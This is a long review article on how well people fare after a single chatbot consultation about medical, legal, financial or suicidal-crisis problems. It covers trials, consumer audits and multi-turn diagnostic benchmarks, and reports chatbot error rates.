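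The models also misread some messages. In two of the 30 conversations, the model expanded on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia", instead of considering the symptoms broadly. In another conversation, the model gave a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

Two participants described the haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that participant to seek emergency care, but it advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, though sudden onset is an important clue that a doctor would also have used. But the three symptoms both participants mentioned can also be signs of meningitis, so the advice to lie down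 was dangerous even without any mention of sudden onset.

Participants often failed to pick out the models' good suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random. Some participants seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

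Longer conversations helped some people and hurt others. In one about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant guided it to the right answer. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model's first answer was correct, but it added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more details. A user who stopped after one turn would have missed the correction in the first case and avoided the errors in the other two. The later turns probably did more good than harm, given how many first messages were incomplete, but the trial didn't measure this.

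Bean and colleagues also reran the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, to see whether simulation could replace human participants. The simulated patients did better than people, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

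The simulations also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another at choosing a level of care, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher. At naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. The chatbots' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were also largely unrelated to how well participants did. A developer who relied on these simulations would have expected the chatbots to help, though a better simulator than GPT-4o might come closer to the real results.

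### One ready-made answer

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that most closely matches a single exchange, because participants had no conversation. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read a short case that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then read one ready-made answer and chose again.

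About half of them saw ChatGPT's reply to a message that contained the whole case and asked how urgent it was. The others saw the result from Ada, which is a symptom-checking app, not an LLM chatbot. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* describes Ada's algorithm as a Bayesian network, a statistical model that uses the user's answers to a series of questions to work out how likely each condition is.

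Reading ChatGPT's reply made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Reading Ada's result raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%.

The researchers had supplied the full case, so incomplete messages can't explain why ChatGPT failed to help. Its replies may have changed too few people's minds. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of people who saw Ada's result in this trial revised their view of the urgency, compared with 17% of those who saw ChatGPT's. In separate interviews with 24 people who tried one of the two systems, some complained that the answers were generic or contained more information than they could take in.

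ChatGPT's advice may also have been little better than the participants' own judgment. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that LLMs chose the right urgency in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. Someone who is right 55% of the time gains only five percentage points by always deferring to an adviser who is right 60% of the time. Kopka and colleagues had picked Ada because it was one of the best symptom checkers in earlier studies. The accuracy of such apps ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% in the review, so a weaker one could have made people's decisions worse.

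### One conversation about a personal problem

Trials of personal advice have to use measures such as whether people follow the advice and how they feel afterwards, because no panel can set a correct answer for whether a stranger should leave a job. Trials of medical advice can check it against a panel's judgment when doctors can agree on the answer, such as who needs an ambulance.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, in most cases about a health, work or relationship problem of their own. The study took place in July 2025, and most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

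The researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific and actionable advice, and whether they included personal details that the participant had given beforehand. Each of the eight combinations had its own group (a 2×2×2 design). A ninth group, the control, talked with the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Including personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two variations made no detectable difference.

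People reported following high-stakes advice nearly as often as trivial advice. An AI model rated the main advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. More than 60% of people whose advice scored "high" or "very high" said they had followed it, as did 62% of those who described their own problem as very severe.

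Reversibility is the most important of the three ratings for someone who can't come back to the chatbot, and a combined score can't isolate it. Advice to train for a marathon takes a lot of time to follow, but the runner can stop whenever they like. The trial therefore doesn't show whether people follow irreversible advice as readily as other advice.

Little of the advice appeared harmful. A second AI model, trained on the judgments of clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, checked every message before the participant saw it and had GPT-4o rewrite any it flagged. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Because each participant received many messages, 22 of the 2,302 (0.96%) would have seen at least one of these without the filter. Asking GPT-4o to stress safety did not reduce the number of harmful messages.

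These rates depend on what counts as harmful, and the experts often disagreed about that. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples before training the filter. They also reviewed only flagged messages, so the 0.09% excludes any harmful messages the filter missed.

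The advice did not produce a lasting gain in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short depression and anxiety questionnaires, with similar rates in every group. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not, but so did people in the control group who had followed advice about a hobby. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to make a change both follow suggestions and feel better.

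### What "I followed the advice" can show

In the control group, 59.5% of people also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some of them surely had, since the chatbot made plenty of suggestions about hobbies too. But with a control figure that high, it is hard to treat the other group's 75.6% as a measure of the chatbot's influence over serious decisions. Even the 16-point gap between the groups is an imperfect measure, because the advice differed in kind, and trying a new recipe is easier than confronting a manager.

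Suppose someone already plans to see a GP about back pain, and the chatbot recommends seeing a GP, stretching every morning, buying a better chair and keeping a pain diary. Three weeks later they have seen the GP but followed none of the other recommendations. They can truthfully report that they followed the advice, even though they would have seen the GP anyway. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want.

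The self-reports are useful for comparing groups that differed only in the model's instructions. Participants' wish to please the researchers should be about as strong whether or not the model had their personal details, so the four-point rise probably reflects a real effect of personalisation. The reports also make it implausible that most people dismiss what a chatbot recommends. But the trial can't show whether people would follow harmful advice, because the filter removed the harmful advice it detected. Participants also had weeks in which to ask a friend, a doctor or another chatbot, so for many of them this may not have been a single-shot interaction.

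*More than Decision Support* (2026) uses a diary to rely less on patients' memory. Each day, patients submitted transcripts of their chatbot conversations and described any visit to a doctor, so researchers can compare the advice with what happened next. But the diaries cover people who use chatbots repeatedly, and patients who report to a researcher every day may behave more carefully than usual.

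*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measured a decision directly. Participants entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the choice first with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to donate.

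This result may differ from the 75.6% because Luettgau's participants brought a problem they wanted help with, while the lottery participants faced a question about their own generosity, on which many people already have a view. The lottery experiment had about 150 people in each group, so it could also have missed a small effect. It does show that people can like advice without acting on it.

### What people did after one symptom assessment

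Medical records show what patients did without relying on their memory. Cotte and colleagues followed 1,470 adults who completed an Ada assessment through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Before the assessment and again after reading Ada's report, participants said where they planned to seek care. The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits in the following 14 days and emailed participants who had none. They learned what 721 participants had done.

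Only 45% of people followed the plan they had immediately after the assessment. About 32% chose less urgent care than they had planned and 19% chose more urgent care, while the rest had been unsure. This is a serious problem for studies that measure only users' stated plans. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, for example, covers 116,890 assessments from 2025 on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker that offered both a questionnaire and an LLM chat. It records where users said they would go, not where they went.

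People who departed from their plan often got more appropriate care than they had planned. Three senior doctors, who did not know what Ada had recommended, judged what level of care was appropriate for each non-emergency visit. By their judgment, 30.0% of people had an appropriate plan before the assessment and 35.3% had one afterwards, but 64.4% received appropriate care.

Ada's report on its own accounts for at most about five points of the rise from 30% to 64%, since participants stated their second plan before the app showed them buttons for booking appointments. They could then book a video consultation or a same-day appointment with a primary care doctor, and many who had planned to see a specialist saw one of these doctors instead. Their symptoms also had up to two weeks to get better or worse. The study had no control group, and Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate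 these influences.

There was also no significant link between the quality of Ada's advice and the quality of people's decisions, after adjusting for other factors. Ada recommended the right urgency in 77% of the cases the doctors reviewed, and good decisions were fairly common too.

Of the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 chose another level of care. The doctors could rate the follow-up visits of 29 of these people and judged that 27 had not needed emergency care. The other two had pneumonia and a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had recommended emergency care to both, but one saw a primary care doctor and the other a specialist. A grader who looked only at the advice would have counted both cases as successes.

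The sample leaves out many of the people who get no further advice after using the app. CUF invited 33,746 of its app's users, but to join the study they had to agree to share the report with one of its doctors, which mainly appeals to people who intend to see one. The researchers never learned what 749 participants did, and they could not judge the decisions of the 50 known to have stayed at home, because no doctor had examined them. Users who read the report, don't seek care and get worse are therefore likely to be missing from the results. Several of the researchers work for Ada, although a statistician at CUF audited the analysis. The Sichuan hospital experiment did have a randomised control group, but its patients already had appointments.

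### Do newer models close the gap?

The Oxford participants used models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the gap persists. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), published in August, still relies on the Oxford trial for evidence of how patients fare with these systems. It tests newer models only by querying them directly.

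The 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the facts, so more medical knowledge alone would not close the gap in naming conditions. A newer model could still help people more by choosing the level of care more accurately, misreading fewer messages or putting one clear recommendation ahead of a list of possibilities. But if the user doesn't mention a symptom, any model can account for it only by asking about it or covering the possibility in its answer.

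Two studies from Google in 2026 involved real users, but neither compared them with people who had no chatbot. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 US adults prepare for medical visits with either a purpose-built assistant or a chatbot that ran on the same model with minimal instructions. The purpose-built assistant fitted the patient's health context in 98.9% of conversations, compared with 90.4% for the other chatbot. Participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings, so a developer can't assume that a clinician would approve of advice that satisfies users.

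In the other study, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a chat for the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six chats. Even with no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could be as high as about 3%. A person consulting a chatbot alone also has no physician to correct its other errors.

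## What is known about one-off advice on law, money and suicidal crisis?

In the Oxford trial, people consulted a chatbot and then made a decision that doctors could mark right or wrong. No comparable trial seems to exist for legal problems, consumer disputes or suicidal crisis. Researchers in these fields have mostly put prepared questions to chatbots and graded the replies.

### Law

Courts enforce deadlines and signed agreements even against people who misunderstood them. A tenant who misses the deadline for answering an eviction claim can lose without a hearing, and someone who signs a settlement usually gives up the right to ask for more. In a US deportation case, the effects of a missed deadline may be impossible to undo.

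In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested what chatbots tell people who have no lawyer. They started with 65 US court cases about people who had received legal help from someone without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They rewrote each case as a first-person description followed by three scripted requests, and sent these to 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026. An AI model then sorted the 26,910 replies into general legal information, which anyone may give, and advice on the user's own situation, which most US states reserve for lawyers.

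By this count, 58.4% of replies gave legal advice, and newer chatbots gave it more often. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the advice. A tenant who must answer an eviction claim by tomorrow and can't afford a lawyer may be better off with specific advice than with a general account of the law, so a chatbot that gives legal advice less often isn't necessarily safer for them.

Four attorneys each judged the quality of ten conversations. Their main complaint was that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts. After a car accident, for example, chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries, even though clients tend to mention only the injuries that seem most serious to them, such as broken bones. When a homeowner asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models recommended steps such as filing for bankruptcy without asking whether a delay would help. But the immigration attorney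 objected when a chatbot asked about arrests and overstayed visas, because lawyer-client privilege doesn't protect what a user tells a chatbot.

The researchers fixed the user's next two messages in advance, so better questions from the AI could not have improved its later replies in this test. A real user with only one message can't answer the AI's questions either. A reply that names the facts that would change the advice would help that user.

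The attorneys also found clear errors. Some chatbots omitted forms needed for an immigration application, so the authorities might reject it. Another chatbot suggested threatening to report an insurer to the regulator, which one attorney warned might count as extortion. Forty conversations are too few to show how common such errors are.

About 81% of replies suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation. In 22 of the 23 models, this rate fell between the first reply and the second, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. Escher and colleagues see the drop as a reason to test longer conversations. Because of the drop, a three-turn average also understates how often people who leave after the first reply get a referral. However, a referral is of little use if the deadline passes before they can get an appointment.

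The best-documented failure of a legal chatbot in public use is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched in 2023 for small business owners. In April 2024, Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that it misstated local policies. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, reporters from The Markup and The City tested the chatbot and found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers.

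The people most at risk from these answers were waiters and tenants, who never saw them. An employer who followed the advice might have been satisfied with it, so a survey of users would probably have missed the problem.

The city kept the chatbot online but added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice and told users to double-check them through the links provided, according to The City's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). That safeguard depends on users following the links, which people in Pew's search data rarely did. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) later concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported in January that the new mayor planned to remove it but the city had not set a date. VICE reports that he has since discontinued it.

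### Money and consumer rights

Some financial mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A person who puts too much of their savings into shares can usually sell some next month, though perhaps at a loss. But money transferred to a fraudster may never be recovered, and a customer who cancels a contract too early may owe the exit fee regardless of what a chatbot told them.

In September 2025, the UK consumer group Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, using a clean browser each time. It published the results that November in *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. Experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (mainly whether the answer gave clear warnings). Combined scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. ChatGPT, the most widely used, scored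 64%.

These scores are a poor guide to which tool will make a costly mistake. When asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, ChatGPT and Copilot missed that the real limit was £20,000 and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that Meta AI corrected the error despite having the lowest overall score. Perplexity had the highest score, but when asked about tax refunds it linked to companies that charge high fees for help the government provides free.

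Other answers could have damaged a user's legal position. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract. Meta AI and Google's AI summaries said that people with slow broadband could leave any contract without a penalty, but this applies only to providers that have signed a voluntary code.

Which? advises people to refine their question if the first answer is unclear. That wouldn't help the ISA saver, who has no reason to doubt a clear answer and so depends on the assistant to correct the mistake without being asked. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) found that a model had to be directed to correct a financial misconception for the conversation to help. Talking to a model instructed only to discuss the misconception worked no better than reflecting alone, and undirected conversations could entrench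 the false belief.

In a newer test, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools, which scored between 60% and 68%. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist. Copilot and Google's summaries quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When testers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without naming their country, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, but UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on the shorter period might discover the mistake only when the insurer refused a claim.

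Each of the five criteria in this test was worth 20 points out of 100, so an answer that scored zero for accuracy could still score 80 overall. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, argues in Rowe's podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* that the harm would be enormous even if only one user in 20 got answers like these. He is right about the scale, but one bad answer can't show whether the true rate is one in 20 or one in 2,000.

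Academic studies of investment advice better show how much depends on a single message. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, gave seven recent models the profiles of 800 real US households and asked what share of their savings to hold in stocks. They changed only the answer to one question about willingness to take risks, using answers the same people had given two years apart. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most 4.2 points. For someone with $50,000 in savings, a 30-point difference is $15,000.

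In a scripted test with a mistaken first answer, one clarifying question cut the average difference from 33.5 points to 1.9. This works only if the client stays to answer it. Bakshi and colleagues also tried an approach that needs no reply, warning the models in advance that people's answers to the risk question are unreliable. The warning made some models' advice steadier, but it raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for people who had said they would take no risk.

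In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 952 US adults write their own requests, then simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. In the simulation, most people would have more diversified investments and larger savings than they do now. But the model recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even to people with enough savings to avoid them.

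People follow such advice only in part. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide up a hypothetical pension balance, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 81% revised their choice, and the difference between the two groups' final portfolios was roughly 37% of the difference between the recommendations. If the same share applied to the US households, a 30-point change in the advice would change their holdings by about 11 points, though people may respond differently when the money is real.

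### Suicidal crisis

A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may be in immediate danger, and an unhelpful first reply may end the conversation. The chatbot can do harm by providing information that makes an attempt more dangerous or by failing to direct the person to help.

Ryan McBain and colleagues published the best-known test in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. McBain's team explained in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) that 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The lowest-risk questions asked for statistics, and the highest-risk ones asked for information that could make an attempt more lethal. The researchers recorded whether each reply answered directly rather than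 refusing or redirecting the user. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds* reports that they collected the replies in October 2024, so the models are now old.

According to a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, no chatbot directly answered the very-high-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes the chatbots barely distinguished levels of risk, and the odds of a direct answer were not significantly lower for high-risk questions than for very-low-risk ones. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

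McBain and several new colleagues repeated the test in March 2026 with five newer models and reported the results in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They asked every question 100 times through each public website and 100 times through the API, the connection developers use to build their own products. The chatbots gave direct answers to 4.6% of very-high-risk questions and 48.4% of high-risk ones on the websites, compared with 24.8% and 80.1% through the API. A test that uses only the API, as McBain's first study did, can therefore misrepresent what ordinary users see.

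Replies also varied between runs. One website directly answered a particular very-high-risk question in 25 of 100 runs, so a tester who asked it once would have had a 75% chance of missing the problem. Estimating the per-draw failure rate (the probability that one randomly sampled answer fails) requires repeated runs, but Which? graded one answer per question.

One of the 30 questions was a first disclosure, in which the user reports having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. A direct answer to this question is helpful, and typically gives a crisis line and urges the person to talk to someone. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama each answered directly in 90 to 100 of 100 runs on their websites. Grok never did on its website but always did through the API. Some of its website replies may still have named a crisis service, because the researchers also counted redirections as indirect answers.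 An overall average of direct answers therefore mixes questions about lethal methods, where a low rate is reassuring, with requests for help, where it is worrying.

About a quarter of the websites' direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions included no referral to a crisis service or mental health professional. These answers made up roughly 6% of all the websites' replies at those two risk levels. The study doesn't report how many refusals included a referral, though a refusal without one may also leave someone without help.

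Cantor and colleagues did not grade the quality of the answers. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a separate evaluation of quality, in which none of 29 commercial chatbot agents responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. In another study, general-purpose models rated the most urgent veterans' cases as less urgent than clinicians did, while GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025) reports a comparison in which all the general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, as did 46.7% of the companion chatbots.

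### Which medical findings carry over

The evidence in all three fields is thinner than in medicine, mainly because so few studies involve people making decisions.

| Study | What it tested | Real users | Outcomes followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escher and colleagues | Three scripted turns | No | No |
| Which?, 2025 | One answer | No | No |
| Which?, newer test | One answer, with replies on the mortgage question | No | No |
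| Bakshi and colleagues | One answer, plus a scripted clarification | No, but real household data | No |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | One answer at a time | People wrote the requests | Simulated only |
| Choi and colleagues | One fixed recommendation | Yes | Hypothetical choice only |
| McBain and colleagues | One answer, 100 runs | No | No |
| Cantor and colleagues | One answer, 100 runs | No | No |

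Elbarbary and colleagues found only 11 eligible studies on chatbots and suicide risk. One was a small randomised trial in which a purpose-built chatbot improved the care that emergency departments delivered, but those patients already had clinicians nearby.

The Oxford finding that first messages often leave out important facts probably applies to law and money as well. The problem may be worse in law, because a tenant may not realise that the date on a letter matters, whereas a patient at least knows where it hurts. The attorneys' experience with accident victims also suggests this. Users probably find legal and financial advice as hard to judge as medical advice. Like the health trials, the Korean pension experiment suggests that people neither ignore a chatbot's advice nor simply copy it.

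The medical error rates can't be applied to law, money or suicidal crisis. Neither can the comparison with search engines, since the Oxford control group could use the NHS website. When facts are missing in a medical case, an assistant can send the user to an emergency department, where someone will examine them, and it can send a suicidal person to a crisis line or the emergency services. The other fields often lack such a fallback. Legal aid organisations turn many people away, and a lawyer may cost more than the sum in dispute. In money matters the cautious course is often to wait, which is fine for someone choosing an ISA, but someone who has just paid a fraudster needs to call the bank at once.

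## What do benchmarks assume about a second message?

Like the studies of law, money and suicidal crisis, benchmarks grade replies to prepared messages, but on a much larger scale. How much we can learn from a score about a user who writes only once depends on what the benchmark's designers expected to happen after the first message.

Exam-style benchmarks don't need a second message, because each vignette contains every fact the model needs and the model answers once. The designers of conversational benchmarks consider this unrealistic, so they hide most of the facts and let the model ask for them, while a second model plays the user. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulated user gives a stored reply whenever the model asks the right question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also assumes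 a reply, since it defines the user as someone who answers every question the assistant asks.

### The diabetes case, scored both ways

Suppose the person with type 1 diabetes and no working meter writes that they have been throwing up since this morning and asks what to do.

An exam writer would turn this into a vignette with the patient's age, a very high blood sugar reading and a blood test showing too much acid, and would ask for the diagnosis. A model that answers "diabetic ketoacidosis" gets the mark. But the person can't take that reading and hasn't had that blood test. The mark shows that the model can recognise ketoacidosis from a full set of results, but not what it would tell someone who has none of them.

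In a conversational benchmark, the opening message is short and the other facts are in a hidden record. When the model asks for the blood sugar, the simulated patient gives the reading. The model then asks about fluids, breathing and recent insulin doses, gets an answer each time, and is marked correct for naming ketoacidosis after six questions. The real person, who has only one interaction, would have received only the question about blood sugar, which they couldn't measure because their meter doesn't work.

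Suppose another model first tells the person to go to hospital at once if they can't keep fluids down, then asks the same six questions. It gets the same score because it reaches the same final diagnosis, although only this model gave the person any useful advice before they had to stop.

A more careful designer could have the simulated patient say that the meter is broken. That would make the case more realistic, but the patient would still be replying, which gives the model another turn.

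### Why scores fall when facts arrive in pieces

Many of these conversational tests build on a result that Laban and Hayashi (2025) reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising, and cut each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only in later turns says how many snowballs he needs and how fast he makes them.

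The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept about 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the cause. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made results much less reliable.

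This is mildly good news for someone with only one message, because models do best when they get all the information at once. But that person has to know what to include, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when they leave something out, because the simulated user keeps adding facts until the model solves the problem or there are none left to add. Laban and Hayashi acknowledge that real users may never supply everything, or may give up in frustration.

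In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in medicine, using 1,387 diagnostic cases from medical exams and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Fifteen models diagnosed each case first from a structured record, then by interviewing a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower with the interview. The best interviewer, Kimi-K2.5, fell from 72% to 42%. The models had to write out their own diagnosis in both conditions, so a change of answer format can't explain the drop.

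Accuracy rose with longer interviews but levelled off after about 6 to 12 turns, even though most questions stayed relevant. On 60 hard cases, three resident physicians using the same interface got 48% right in about seven turns, while five models averaged 27% in about twelve. The simulated patient could therefore provide enough information for a better diagnosis, but the models often failed to ask for it or use it.

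These results are weak evidence of how good a first reply would be. The model playing the doctor begins every consultation by saying hello and asking how it can help. Under its instructions, it must ask about one topic at a time and may not recommend specific treatments, and only the diagnosis on its last line counts towards accuracy. A patient who left after a few turns would probably have learned nothing about what to do. The model also starts with examination findings, which a chatbot on someone's phone would not have, and pretends to have just collected them.

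The scoring also penalises some answers that would serve a patient well. Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 failed consultations and found that in 40% of them the model had hedged or talked in general terms about further tests. Hedging is a failure if the task is to name a disease, but it would be good advice to tell the person with diabetes that they may have ketoacidosis or a stomach infection, and that they need to go to hospital either way if they can't keep fluids down.

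### What the final score hides

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, recorded each model's first answer as well as its last. They cut 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and showed 11 models one piece per turn. At the start, the models received the question, the answer options and instructions to wait until they had enough information before answering. They could answer at any turn and change their answer later.

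The models often answered early, with more than 55% of first answers coming within the first two turns. Med42-v2-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered almost every case before receiving any facts about the patient. The table gives results for the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model | All facts at once | First answer | Final answer | Cases never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
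| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 0.2% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-5-mini's final answers were almost as good as those it gave when it had all the facts at once. But in 20% of the cases it answered, its first answer was wrong and its final answer was right. The reverse happened in only 1.7%. A user who acted on a wrong first answer would not have benefited from the later correction.

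Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers were correct 87.7% of the time, but this overstates how well it would serve someone who leaves early. The figure must exclude the 21.7% of cases it never answered, because the two percentages add up to more than 100%. If an unanswered case counts as a failure, its first answer was right in about 69% of all cases, compared with 76% for GPT-5-mini. It also took longer to answer. In cases with nine turns, it gave its first answer after 6.5 turns on average, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5-mini.

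Fang and colleagues conclude that people should hold back the diagnostic question until the model has seen the evidence. This is sensible for a doctor who has the whole chart and can choose when to ask, but it doesn't help someone who can send only one message and needs the best advice the model can give on the facts it has. A developer who trained a model to wait to raise its score on this test could make it worse for that person.

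Laboratory results also prompted early answers. When the researchers moved these results to the second turn, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75% of cases. When the same results came in the middle or at the end, it answered upon receiving them in only 13.9% and 8.3% of cases. Few people at home have laboratory results, but many can report one striking number, such as a temperature or a blood pressure reading. Such a number might also prompt a model to answer early, though the experiment didn't test this.

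Later turns can also spoil a good first answer. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test medical triage chatbots on WhatsApp. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care. When the user played down the symptom without adding any new medical information, the chatbot withdrew its advice, so the user would have been better off leaving after the first reply.

### Does a fuller first answer cost accuracy later?

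A developer might worry that improving first answers would make the rest of the conversation worse, and Laban and Hayashi provide some evidence for this. In programming and arithmetic, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. Their explanation is that an early answer contains guesses about missing facts, and the model keeps relying on those guesses after the user supplies the real facts. But the models chose when to answer, so the early and late groups may also have contained different problems.

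In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) argue for such a trade-off in medicine. They collected 2,437 conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer patients' questions. They gave five models the patients' messages from 238 of these conversations, keeping the messages in order, and had GPT-4o compare each reply with the physician's. A reply earned full marks only if its explanation, next steps, urgency and safety warnings matched.

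| Model | First question | Third question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | −16.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | −25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | −7.0 |

The two models with the best first answers lost the most. Munnangi and Savage attribute this partly to long, confident first answers that the model then has trouble moving away from, but their data don't fit this explanation well. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest drop, even though its replies were the shortest of the five models, at 227 words on average.

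Munnangi and Savage also ran a test that weakens the argument further. They replaced the model's earlier answers with the physician's. If the model's own earlier answers had caused the decline, scores on the third question should have recovered, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only 3.6 points and GPT-5 dropped from 59.0 to 50.0. They conclude that most of the decline occurs because follow-up questions are harder. GPT-5 still had the highest score on the third question, so a developer who picked the model with the best first answers would also have picked the best one for longer conversations.

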